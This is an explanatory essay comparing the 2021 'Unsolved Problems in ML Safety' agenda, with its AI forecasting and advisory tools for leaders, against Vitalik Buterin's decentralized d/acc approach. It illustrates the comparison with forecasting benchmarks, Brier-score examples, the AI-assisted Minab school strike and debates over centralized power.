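# Stronger institutions or distributed defense: two models of resilience to AI

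## Two proposals for protecting society from advanced AI

Resilience to artificial intelligence is a society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm, including harm people do with AI and harm AI systems do on their own. Most AI safety research concerns the systems themselves, for instance how to make a model honest or hard to trick, while resilience work concerns what surrounds them, such as the software that hospitals and power grids depend on, defenses against disease, and the judgment of officials in a crisis. Two proposals differ over who should do this work. In 2021 four machine-learning researchers suggested building tools to improve cyberdefense and to help political leaders and military command centers make decisions. In 2023 the programmer Vitalik Buterin proposed speeding up protective technology that people can use without trusting a central authority. He named the idea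 d/acc, short for defensive accelerationism.

In October 2026 there was a security scare over PHP, a programming language that powers some 70% of websites. Whittaker (2026) reported in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that a security team had used AI earlier that year to build working attacks on old flaws in the language. Such an attack lets an intruder run code on someone else's server without logging in. Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know About 'Critical' PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*, gave the severity as 9.2 out of 10.

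Under the 2021 proposal, a country would have software that watches for intrusions and predicts an attack's next phase. Advisory systems could also tell the responsible minister how likely mass break-ins were and which options the staff had overlooked. The response would then depend a good deal on how well the minister chose. In Buterin's proposal, most of the defense happens at individual sites. Each site runs software whose parts are isolated from one another, so that a break-in stays small. Each operator has tools for finding the vulnerability and checking the repair, and doesn't have to wait for an official to understand the problem.

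The real response had elements of both stronger institutions and distributed defense. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency urged organizations to list their PHP systems and patch them immediately, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted PHP Research Uncovers Flaws as Maintainers Triage Reports* (2026). The people who ran those systems were responsible for patching them.

### The two texts

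Dan Hendrycks (UC Berkeley), Nicholas Carlini (Google), John Schulman (OpenAI) and Jacob Steinhardt (UC Berkeley) published *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* in 2021. The paper sets out four technical problems: making models withstand attacks and rare events, monitoring them for misuse and hidden abilities, aligning them with human values, and systemic safety. Systemic safety is their term for using machine learning to reduce hazards in the setting where AI is used, such as insecure software and poor decisions by institutions. They called the work on decisions speculative. They said they focused on machine learning experiments because they expected most of their readers to be technical researchers.

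Buterin (2023) wrote *My techno-optimism* for people who build and fund technology. He created Ethereum at 19, and Fortune (2023) described it as the world's second-most-valuable blockchain. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers maintain with no single owner. His essay runs to about 10,000 words and covers a much wider range of topics than the 2021 agenda, including supply chains that survive a war, air filters and vaccines, computer security, and tools for telling true claims from false ones. Some of this was already his own work. Besides the cryptography, he wrote about Balvi, an organization that grew out of a windfall of cryptocurrency and funds open-source projects against airborne disease.

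### The manifesto that Buterin answered

Buterin published his essay on November 27, 2023, six weeks after the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). Andreessen argues that technology is the only perpetual source of growth, that more technology can solve any material problem, and that free markets direct its development better than planners can. He calls the combination of technology and markets the "techno-capital machine", a phrase he borrows from the writer Nick Land, and he wants people to drive it forward deliberately. He believes slowing AI down would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, which he calls "a form of murder". He also describes a sixty-year campaign of demoralization against technology, under names such as "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "risk management".

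Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is the view that people should speed up technological progress in general. It had been gaining followers through 2023, and Andreessen listed one of its best-known advocates, who posts as Beff Jezos, first among his "patron saints".

Buterin shares much of this outlook. He thinks regulators have done terrible harm by delaying medicines and vaccines, and that delaying technology in general by even a decade does far more harm than people tend to admit. But he also thinks some technologies make the world safer much more reliably than others, and he doubts that the pursuit of profit will pick them out. He points out that the ozone layer is recovering because countries agreed to the Montreal Protocol and acted on it, and that solar panels improved because engineers, companies and governments spent decades developing and funding them. He is also uneasy about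 e/acc enthusiasm for military technology, which seems to him to require confidence that the dominant power will be on the good side of most conflicts, now and in the future.

### Who protects, and at what cost

A central institution is a body whose decisions bind or protect many others. Examples include governments, military commands, and international agencies. A dominant AI company also counts, because its choices about what a model may do affect everyone who relies on that model.

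Distributed defense is protection that many separate people or organizations run for themselves, and that no single party can switch off or misuse. An air filter in a classroom is one example. A web browser that takes its security updates from one company is harder to classify, because it runs on each user's own machine but the company can change it for everyone at once. Many real protections fall between distributed and centralized, and Buterin describes centralized control as a spectrum.

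The offense-defense balance is the cost of an attack compared with the cost of protecting against it. Suppose an attacker can try a new flaw on a million websites for $500, while each site has to pay a technician $50 for the hour it takes to fix. Defending all the sites would cost $50 million, or 100,000 times what the attacker spent. If automatic patching cut the hour to a few seconds, the ratio would fall sharply even though the attacker's costs had stayed the same. Hendrycks and colleagues feared that AI would instead shift the balance toward attackers by giving them a "larger menu of options that require negligible effort".

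### Differential technology development

Buterin traces d/acc to differential technology development, an older idea from effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources). The idea is to speed up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that increase it. He recommends the account in *Differential technology development*, by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022). They credit the concept to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, though Nielsen (2024) finds the term in a Bostrom paper from 2002.

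If a dangerous capability arrives in year 10 and the protection against it arrives in year 15, society is exposed for five years. Bringing the protection forward by three years, or delaying the capability by three years, cuts the exposure to two years.

In a summary of their paper, Sandbrink and colleagues sort the relevant technologies into four kinds. In climate change, the case they start from, a coal plant is a risk-increasing technology. Carbon capture is a safety technology because it modifies the plant to do less harm. A sea wall would be a defensive technology because it limits the damage without changing the plant. Solar power is a substitute because it provides a similar benefit at lower risk. By these definitions, most of the 2021 agenda concerns safety technologies, because robustness, monitoring and alignment all deal with the AI model itself. Systemic safety and d/acc lean toward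 defensive technologies, which harden the world around the model.

The order in which technologies arrive matters partly because bans have a mixed record. In his chapter *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, reviews attempts to restrict technologies ranging from margarine to blinding lasers. He concludes that bans can work when a technology needs large and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one body can decide and enforce the ban. They tend to fail when the technology is cheap and easy to hide, when the incentives to get it are strong, or when many parties have a say. None of the bans he reviewed was completely effective. If a dangerous technology will probably arrive eventually, people may still be able to affect what arrives before it. Sandberg imagines a history in which vaccines came before long-range sea voyages and the New World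 escaped its massive pandemics.

The approach requires someone to anticipate what a technology will do and someone to be able to change when it appears. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible, and they offer the approach as an aid to wider governance, not a replacement for it. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), the journal version, replaces their original name for the approach with the phrase in its title. Buterin accepts that technologies will not sort neatly by whether they favor offense or defense. He writes that nuclear weapons favor offense, while nuclear power is neutral between the two.

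Differential technology development leaves open who should decide which technologies to advance. Sandbrink and colleagues offer advice to government funders, regulators, philanthropists and companies. A ministry that built an excellent defensive system and kept sole control of it could fully satisfy their principle, but it would not satisfy Buterin, who asks in *d/acc: one year later* (2025) for technologies that make defense easier without giving central authorities more power. He also puts less weight on delay than Bostrom, who wanted both to speed up defense and to slow down offense. *Beyond Defensive Technology*, an essay surveying these ideas, characterizes d/acc as a variation that emphasizes speeding up defense.

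### The main texts, 2021 to 2026

- 2021: Hendrycks and colleagues publish *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*.
- September 2022: Sandbrink and colleagues complete the first version of their paper on differential technology development.
- October 16, 2023: Andreessen posts his manifesto.
- November 27, 2023: Buterin replies with *My techno-optimism* and introduces d/acc.
- November 29, 2023: Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, reads the essay as a serious attempt at differential technology development.
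- 2024: Buterin discusses the essay in an interview with 80,000 Hours, whose host also points listeners to a program for founders of defensive-technology companies at the British firm Entrepreneur First.
- July 2024: the journal *Science and Public Policy* publishes the Sandbrink paper under its new title.
- November 2024: Buterin (2024), in *The d/acc Vision*, speaks at a one-day d/acc summit during Devcon, an Ethereum conference.
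- January 5, 2025: Buterin revises the program in *d/acc: one year later* and takes up the regulation of AI.
- 2026: the essayist Scott Alexander uses the label "Plan C" for a fallback in which safety-minded AI companies race ahead and use their lead to make powerful AI safe.

### Where the proposals overlap

"Stronger institutions" and "distributed defense" describe what each proposal emphasizes, but the two are not opposites. The proposals are also different kinds of document. Hendrycks and colleagues listed research problems for their field, and they called their treatment of systemic safety incomplete. Buterin set out a political philosophy as well as a list of things to build.

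Much of what Hendrycks and colleagues wanted would suit Buterin. They urged researchers to work on clearly defensive techniques, and a program that finds and repairs insecure code is as useful to the owner of a small website as to a government ministry. They also did not assume that those in charge would behave well. They warned that competition may push both companies and regulators to take shortcuts on safety, and that lobbying may obstruct regulation.

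Buterin also gives central institutions a substantial role. In 2025 he favored legal liability for harm done with AI. If that proved too weak, he would support a mechanism for major international bodies to jointly halt most of the world's industrial AI hardware for a year or two. Both proposals also include forecasting. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted machine-learning systems that give leaders estimates of how likely geopolitical events and epidemics are. Buterin promotes prediction markets, where people bet on such events and anyone, including a health minister, can read the odds from the prices.

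## Better tools for the leaders who make the decisions

The 2021 agenda discusses leaders for about a page near the end, in a section on systemic safety whose other half is about computer security. Hendrycks and colleagues reasoned that AI models run alongside ordinary software, so an attacker could take control of an autonomous system by breaking into the software around it. Some models may also be unsuitable for wide release, and their owners will need secure computers to store them. Their remedies include models that write patches and detect intruders, impersonators, disguised malicious code and programs sending data they shouldn't. To judge warnings about an attack's next phase, they suggested measuring lead time, precision (the share of alarms that are real), recall (the share of real attacks that set off an alarm) and the quality of the explanation.

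The half about leaders has the heading "Improved Epistemics and Decision Making". Epistemics here means how people form their beliefs and how accurate those beliefs are. This is the half that Hendrycks and colleagues called speculative, and their case for it comes down to five claims:

1. Institutions such as governments and military commands may direct the most powerful AI systems.
2. A technology that works exactly as designed is still dangerous when the people in charge of it decide badly.
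3. Some of the most dangerous decisions come from misreading a situation or overlooking something important, especially in a crisis.
4. Machine learning can give leaders more accurate forecasts and draw their attention to what they have overlooked.
5. Leaders who have this help will decide better.

Their evidence that reliable technology can be dangerous comes from the Cold War. Nuclear weapons were reliable, but misunderstandings and political turbulence led to several close calls. One of the best known happened in September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the satellite warning.

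Petrov's case supports the argument only in part. The danger was a false belief about the enemy, as Hendrycks and colleagues would expect. But that belief came from a machine, and Petrov's doubt about the machine prevented a disaster. So a tool for leaders also needs to help them judge when to ignore it. Elsewhere, the paper treats this as a research problem called calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. When operators can't tell how far to trust a model, they may defer to it and give up too much control.

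Hendrycks and colleagues did not expect rules to replace good judgment. They wrote that robust safety regulation almost always follows a catastrophe. They also noted that Boeing, trying to keep pace with competitors, made unsafe design choices in its 737 MAX and put pressure on inspectors. Two crashes within five months killed 346 people. This is a difficulty for their own proposal, because if competition can sway companies and regulators, it can also sway the leaders who receive the forecasts, and more accurate forecasts don't remove that pressure.

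### What the tools would do

One proposed tool is a forecasting system that would take in news, reports, statistics and other unstructured material and estimate the probability of events in the next few months or years, such as a border conflict, an epidemic or a disruption to an industry. Human forecasters already do this for governments. Hendrycks and colleagues hoped that a machine could use more information, work faster, avoid partisanship and consider more perspectives. They noted that some forecasts were starting to incorporate machine learning, and cited a 2021 experiment led by NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air-defense command.

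Systems like this now exist, and one built by Cassi AI led a major benchmark in July 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent material on each and filters out anything irrelevant or old. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces a final number. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* cites an estimate that this kind of scaffolding improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models.

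The instructions can be simple. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for AI systems, gives its own bots a summary of the news. It tells them to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the answer could be no, and one way it could be yes. It also reminds them that the world usually changes slowly. The bots give a probability after completing these steps.

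The other proposed tool, an advisory system, would suggest what to ask. At first it would supply similar past cases and base rates, meaning how often such things happen. Later versions could identify who has a stake in the decision, propose ways to measure success, suggest options and point out trade-offs. If a health minister wanted to know how likely a new virus was to reach the capital within a month, a forecasting system would answer that question, while an advisory system might point out that the country's only testing laboratory closes for the holidays next week.

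Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, published *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), which shows probabilities from three AI forecasting companies next to those of experts and an online forecasting community. It also gives the AI systems' reasons for their forecasts. Advice is much harder to score than a probability, and Hendrycks and colleagues proposed no measure for it. A list of forty considerations may well include the one that matters, but a tired minister might not find it.

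They also warned that leaders might rely too much on forecasting tools, and that a badly presented forecast could encourage people to take risks. For example, a general who has no idea how an opponent will react may hold back, but may go ahead if a screen shows a 4% chance of escalation, even if that figure is little better than a guess.

### How to score a forecast

The usual measure of a forecaster's accuracy is the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave for each event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

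| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |

Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily and rewards honesty. If an adviser believes the chance of an attack is 70%, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper, as *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains in its review of scoring methods. The property is useful because advisers may be tempted to exaggerate to get attention or to hedge to avoid blame.

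A low score can be weak evidence of skill. If a certain kind of attack happens in one month out of twenty, someone who says 5% every month will score 0.0475 and be perfectly calibrated without following the news. For comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* gives a score of 0.102 for a preview of xAI's Grok 4.20 in October 2025, on a much broader mix of questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which uses 3,000 resolved questions from the betting site Polymarket, therefore compares models with a forecast that ignores the content of every question.

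Hendrycks and colleagues suggested testing a system on pivotal events in history, giving it only data from before each event. However, a model's training data probably includes accounts of how events such as the Cuban missile crisis ended. Organizers of forecasting tournaments now avoid this problem by asking about future events. Pivotal events are also a biased sample. A system that always predicted disaster would do very well on a test made up of disasters, so the test also needs crises that ended without disaster.

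### When a better forecast changes the decision

Suppose a precaution costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100. If the probability of the loss is *p*, doing nothing costs 100*p* on average, so the precaution is worth taking whenever *p* is above 0.1. A minister who puts the risk at 0.05 expects to lose 5 by doing nothing, and will rightly do nothing. If a better forecast raises the risk to 0.2, the expected loss is 20, and the minister will spend 10 to avoid it, saving 10 on average. If a better forecast instead raises the risk from 0.3 to 0.6, the minister takes the precaution either way, so the new forecast has no value for this decision.

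The Brier score ranks these two improvements in the opposite order. If the new forecasts are correct, the expected gain in the score is the square of the change in probability, which is 0.0225 for the forecast that changed the decision and 0.09 for the one that didn't. So a tool can rank higher on a leaderboard without helping anyone decide, and a small improvement can be very valuable if it falls near the threshold for an important choice.

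For extreme dangers, the probability that justifies acting may be tiny. If the disaster would mean losing 10,000 and the precaution still means losing 10, the precaution is worthwhile above a probability of 0.001, so it is justified at 0.002 but not at 0.0005. A forecaster would need a record of thousands of similar cases to show that it could tell those two probabilities apart, and no such record exists for nuclear crises.

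The threshold also depends on how much of the loss the precaution prevents. If it prevents only half, it is worth taking only if the probability of the loss is above 0.2. If an advisory system finds an option that costs 4 and is as effective as the original precaution, the threshold falls to 0.04, and even the original estimate of 0.05 would justify acting. In this example, finding a new option does as much good as improving the forecast. Similarly, Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that regulators can set higher and less intrusive standards if researchers have safety solutions ready for companies to adopt.

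### How well AI forecasts in 2026

On current benchmarks, the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best people. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in the summer 2026 Metaculus tournament. That gap is far too small to rule out luck, and it was 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark ForecastBench, reported in July that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction. *Not So Fast*, a reply from the superforecasters' own firm, Good Judgment, objects that the human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024. The institute uses a statistical adjustment to account for the two-year difference, and acknowledges that the adjustment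 grows less reliable with time. The objection doesn't apply to Metaculus, whose professionals and bots answer the same questions in the same season.

It's less clear how much this would help a leader in a crisis. Typical Metaculus questions asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by a certain date. In a crisis, opponents hide their intentions, and outcomes depend on what the leader does next. Some of the models' skill may also come from betting markets. ForecastBench gives its entrants the current market price on some questions, and *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that by August none of 527 entrants had clearly beaten that price. A good forecaster can also make poor decisions. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Guo, 2026), four leading models forecast all 104 matches and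 placed a virtual $100 bet on each. They made similar predictions, but their returns ranged from a loss of 18% to a gain of 10%. With so few matches, some of that spread is probably luck.

### Information and the incentive to use it

The threshold example assumed that the minister cares about the whole loss. Suppose instead that the minister would take the blame for the full cost of the precaution but only a fifth of the loss, because the disaster would probably come after the next election. The minister's threshold is then 10 divided by 20, or 0.5, so a forecast that rises from 0.05 to 0.2 won't change the decision, even though it should.

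In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation. They estimated that each dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 in damage. If these findings are right, many officials who underspend on preparation don't need a better forecast, because they already know that disasters will come and are responding to what voters reward.

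Low thresholds are a problem even for a well-meaning leader. At a risk of 0.2 the precaution is clearly worth taking, but four times out of five the disaster won't happen and the money will look wasted. After a few such episodes the leader may stop listening to the forecasts. Hendrycks and colleagues discussed the related problem of alarm fatigue, in which people who hear too many false alarms stop responding, and asked for detectors with a low false alarm rate. Better detection can remove many false alarms about intrusions into a computer network, but it helps less with wars and epidemics, because some uncertainty will remain however good the forecaster is.

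Forecasts might change the incentives a little if leaders had to publish them. A minister who spent money preparing for a flood that never came could point to a published risk of 20%, and a minister who did nothing would have to explain why. But leaders would have to agree to this, and the record could embarrass them later, so those with the most to hide have the strongest reason to refuse.

### The school in Minab

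The US military has gone further than most institutions in giving AI to its command staff. Its Maven Smart System, which Palantir built, combines satellite imagery, radar, intelligence reports and other data. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), the system cuts strike planning from hours or days to minutes, and can suggest targets and help staff rank them. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, it helped hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. That is about one every minute and a half, though staff had reviewed many of them in advance.

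One of the strikes hit a girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that it killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

Maven is software that advises a command center, so the strike is relevant to whether leaders decide badly because they lack information. However, Maven is not the forecasting system that Hendrycks and colleagues had in mind, and nobody used it to estimate the probability of a war.

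The US military had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed, but recorded this in a tool that had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites a *Los Angeles Times* investigation. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, and its replacement is years behind schedule.

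In March, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compiled the target list and thought AI would have been unlikely to make the same mistake. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and an internet search would have turned up the school, so a system that combined the two could well have caught the error. This fits the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that machines can gather scattered facts better than an overworked staff.

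But the staff also had warnings. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which draws on CNN's reporting, describes alerts in the military's own target-development platform to recheck old intelligence. Three sources said that officials had ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike. Such an alert is a simple version of the advisory tool, because it raises a crucial consideration while someone can still act on it. If the sources are right, the tool worked, but officials ignored it to avoid a delay.

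Staffing may have mattered too. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reported in September that an unreleased Pentagon review listed cuts to civilian-harm staff among the causes, along with old intelligence and reliance on Palantir's system. The reliance on Palantir would be the over-reliance that Hendrycks and colleagues warned about. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg had reported that Maven recommended the site, while the retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision. These accounts could all be true, because a program can work as designed and still pass along a target from a database that nobody has corrected.

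The Pentagon could settle some of these questions, but by November 26 it had not released its findings. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) called for reform and accountability in March, after reports that investigators had provisionally found the United States responsible for the school strike. In July, Stewart and Ali reported that members of Congress were demanding the findings (*Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). Three days later, CNN reported that leaders had for months put off ordering the usual review of the intelligence behind the strike (*US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, 2026).

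The delay affects the tools as well as the families. No one can calculate a Brier score without a record of what happened, and a command that doesn't examine its mistakes can't know whether its software makes them more or less common. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on civilian harm, made this point to O'Connor. He thinks the biggest risk is that no one checks the answer afterwards, whether a human or a machine made the decision. Lewis also said militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

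*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early US experiments with AI targeting in Somalia reduced civilian harm. Harm rose after the military introduced the technology, although that alone doesn't prove that the technology caused the rise.

Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that commanders use these systems mainly to produce as many valuable targets as possible. He said the systems don't address whether more strikes will win the war. By July the head of US Central Command had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still fighting in November. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted software that identifies "questions worth asking", but a military that wants more strikes will probably buy software that finds targets instead.

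### Someone has to decide

A defender of the 2021 proposal can answer that every rival remedy depends on someone's judgment too. Under legal liability, judges have to decide what a careful AI company would have done. If international bodies gain the power to order the pause that Buterin would accept as a last resort, they have to decide when the danger justifies it. Under distributed defense, a foundation has to choose which protective technologies to fund, and the owner of a small website has to decide whether a security patch can wait until Monday. If forecasts and advice help ministers, they should help these people too, and the tools can be used outside government.

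This reply seems right but incomplete. A few people will still decide on nuclear launches and border closures, and it's better for them to be well informed. It's harder to decide how many more decisions to give them.

Suppose 1,000 website operators each have a 10% chance of wrongly ignoring a warning. About 100 sites will be exposed. If one agency decides for all of them with the same chance of error, the average is also 100, but each decision leaves either every site safe or all 1,000 exposed. A tool that halved the chance of error would halve the average under both arrangements, but the agency could still expose every site at once. Separate decisions protect against this only if the operators' mistakes are also separate. The four models in Guo's World Cup test favored the same result in 92% of matches. Many matches have an obvious favorite, so this is weak evidence about harder judgments,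 but if 1,000 operators rely on a handful of similar models, many may ignore the same warning on the same day.

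## Protective technology that needs no trusted center

Better forecasts help whoever holds power, including people who mean harm. Buterin wants defenses that would work even if such people were in charge. In *My techno-optimism*, published ten days after OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, he objects that too many plans for avoiding disaster would give a few people enormous power, with little outside scrutiny, and trust them to use it well.

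He argues, roughly, that free and decentralized societies tend to survive when people can defend themselves easily. When attack is easy, people fight until the strongest party rules, or they accept a protector who never leaves. Relying on a protector is risky because central authorities often cause the disasters they are supposed to prevent. Distance and limited attention used to restrict how much harm a bad ruler could do, but AI is removing both limits. He concludes that people should speed up technology that makes defense easier and choose designs that don't depend on good people or good AIs being in charge.

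Part of this conclusion would hold even if Buterin's political premises were wrong. An air filter prevents infections whether or not it makes a country more democratic. But a filter works just as well when a ministry installs it, so Buterin needs those premises to explain why people should run their own defenses.

### Who can afford the defense

Suppose raiders threaten 100 villages, each with a harvest worth 100. If a wall costs 10 and keeps the raiders out, each village can build its own and doesn't have to obey anyone. Now suppose walls don't work and only an army costing 1,000 can stop the raiders. No village can pay for the army alone, but all 100 can if they contribute 10 each. Each village still pays 10 for protection, but whoever commands the only army can force them to pay 30 next year.

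Castles are an awkward case for Buterin because they were excellent defenses that also kept lords in power. A lord who could afford one could shelter the nearby villages and rule them. Buterin recognizes this in *d/acc: one year later*, where he asks for defense like Switzerland's, "not like the lords and castles of medieval feudalism". So defense has to be cheap enough for small groups to own as well as cheap compared with attack, and the offense-defense balance captures only the comparison with attack.

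### Mountains, islands and the steppe

Buterin's favorite example is Switzerland. Its provinces, the cantons, hold a great deal of power, voters settle major questions by referendum, and many residents don't know who the president is. He attributes this to excellent political strategy and to the mountains. He also cites Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, where people lived for centuries beyond the reach of the valley states, according to the political scientist James C. Scott. For islands, he draws on the military historian Sarah Paine's contrast between maritime and continental powers. He contrasts these places with the Eurasian steppe, where nothing stops a cavalry army and, as he told 80,000 Hours, the mindset was to conquer or be conquered.

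Political scientists have found support for the idea that threats concentrate power. Douglas Gibler argues in *The Territorial Peace* (2012) that when a neighbor threatens a country's territory, the opposition rallies behind the leader, who can then make extra powers permanent. The country also raises a large land army, which can put down protests at home. On this account, peace is associated with democracy because countries that feel safe have less reason to centralize. *Latent territorial threat and democratic regime reversals*, by Karreth, Tir and Gibler, uses a similar mechanism to explain why some democracies collapse. The threat can be latent, so a leader can benefit from it even when the country isn't at war.

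The island case also has some support. Congdon Fors (2014), in *Do island states have better institutions?*, found that island countries had more democracy and stronger rule of law, even after controlling for other factors. Small countries did better too. But many of the islands in such comparisons are small states that became independent after 1945 and have little in common with the British Empire.

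The great sea powers are a less comfortable example, because the navy that protected Britain also let it conquer people who had no navy. The Dutch and the British produced philosophers of liberty, but they also built empires. The Taipei Times (2023) points out that Spain had a powerful navy and a giant empire in the Americas, and that Japan was a hermit kingdom until it began its own imperial expansion. Paine herself told the Dwarkesh Podcast that only a small subset of countries can defend themselves mainly at sea. According to Foreign Affairs, she now worries that the United States is moving away from the maritime pattern, even though its geography hasn't changed.

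The evidence on mountains is worse for Buterin's argument. *Rugged terrain and rigid hierarchy* (Berkessel, 2025) combined elevation data with surveys of 156,658 people in 78 countries. People in more rugged countries showed more support for military rule and for a strong leader who bypasses democratic processes, even after controls for economic and demographic differences. A second study, of 336,491 people in the 50 US states, found that a higher proportion of supervisors in rugged states acted like bosses rather than partners.

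These surveys cover attitudes and workplaces, and a country with an authoritarian public can still have a democratic constitution. American states also don't invade one another, so the second result probably has nothing to do with defense. Still, if living in mountains led people to value self-government, Berkessel should have found the opposite.

Average ruggedness may be the wrong thing to measure. China is more rugged than Europe, yet it unified early while Europe stayed divided. Inkstick describes a model of how states formed in both places, in which the location of barriers and the productivity of land explained the difference. Geography also doesn't settle a country's politics permanently. Mongolia, on the steppe between Russia and China, has held competitive elections since 1990.

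The claim that threats centralize power looks fairly well supported, but the claim that mountains make people free does not. Buterin's argument mostly depends on the first claim, since he wants to build tools that reduce threats. But security from outsiders doesn't guarantee freedom at home. In a 1959 referendum, Swiss men voted two to one against letting women vote in federal elections, and women didn't gain that right until 1971.

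### When the center is the danger

Buterin's main evidence that central authorities cause disasters is Covid, but he also applies the point to AI. He thinks if a superintelligent AI destroys the world, a military will probably be responsible, because militaries are willing to do frightening things and make mistakes. A government that regulates AI will usually exempt its own military and the companies that work closely with it. He also worries about private choke points, because whoever controls one can gather information or exclude people. For example, spam has made it very hard to run an independent email server, so a few large providers now handle most email.

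These examples show that a center can be dangerous, but not how often it is. A fair count would include the disasters that central institutions prevented, which are harder to see. Buterin himself gave an example of such prevention when he told 80,000 Hours that the intrusive system for controlling nuclear weapons had worked really well because it stayed tightly focused on nuclear weapons.

Buterin doubts that anyone can draw such a clear line around AI. An organization able to stop companies and governments everywhere from building a hugely profitable technology would have to be very powerful, and political factions would compete to take it over. They might then use it against other technologies, such as genetic engineering to raise human intelligence, which he favors.

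How convincing people find this may depend on their experience of authority. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours, traced his own trust in authority to a childhood in Australia, where officials made mistakes but seldom meant harm. Buterin replied that he came from "Mother Russia", and added that governments distrust one another too. Someone who would let their own government control the most powerful AI might feel differently if the government were picked at random from among the major powers.

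In November 2023 Buterin asked his followers whether they would rather see one group monopolize highly advanced AI with a ten-year head start or see everyone wait ten years for it. He ran a separate poll for each of three possible monopolists (a corporation, a government and a multinational body) on each of three platforms. A majority preferred the delay in all nine polls, by at least two to one in seven of them.

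Buterin acknowledged that the samples were small but thought the uniformity of the results made up for it. Nielsen replied that Buterin's followers tend to want alternatives to state-run currency, so their opposition to central control is "what one would expect". People also chose whether to answer, and because the nine polls had similar audiences, they weren't independent tests. The polls offered a choice between a monopoly and a delay, so they can't show how many people would have preferred to release AI to everyone immediately.

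The polls suggest that even people who take the danger seriously would resist a plan for a single AI project. They are also a little awkward for Buterin, who thinks delay is very harmful. He wondered whether people might prefer an outright ban on the most advanced AI research, perhaps with exceptions for medicine, along with a rule that developers open-source whatever remains legal.

### Distance and attention

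Buterin takes the Chinese proverb "the sky is high and the emperor is far away" to mean that even a despot has to delegate, and that local agents dilute his orders. Distance limits the harm a bad emperor can do, though it also prevents him from stopping a nearby strongman from robbing the locals. Buterin thinks modern transport weakened this limit, and that this partly explains the totalitarian empires of the 1940s. Scott similarly wrote that his account of Zomia stops applying after the Second World War, when roads, aircraft and telephones let states reach the hills.

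Buterin expects AI to weaken the limit of attention. In 2023 OpenAI served more than 100 million customers with about 500 employees, or 200,000 customers for each employee. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989 for a population of 16 million, or one for every 180 people. Controlling a population is much harder than answering customers' questions, but a lot of the Stasi's work was listening, reading and filing, much of which software can now do.

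He also fears that robot armies would remove an older check on rulers, which is that soldiers and officials sometimes refuse to cooperate. He credits people in such positions with letting the Berlin Wall open and with preventing nuclear wars. Petrov's decision in 1983 fits the second claim.

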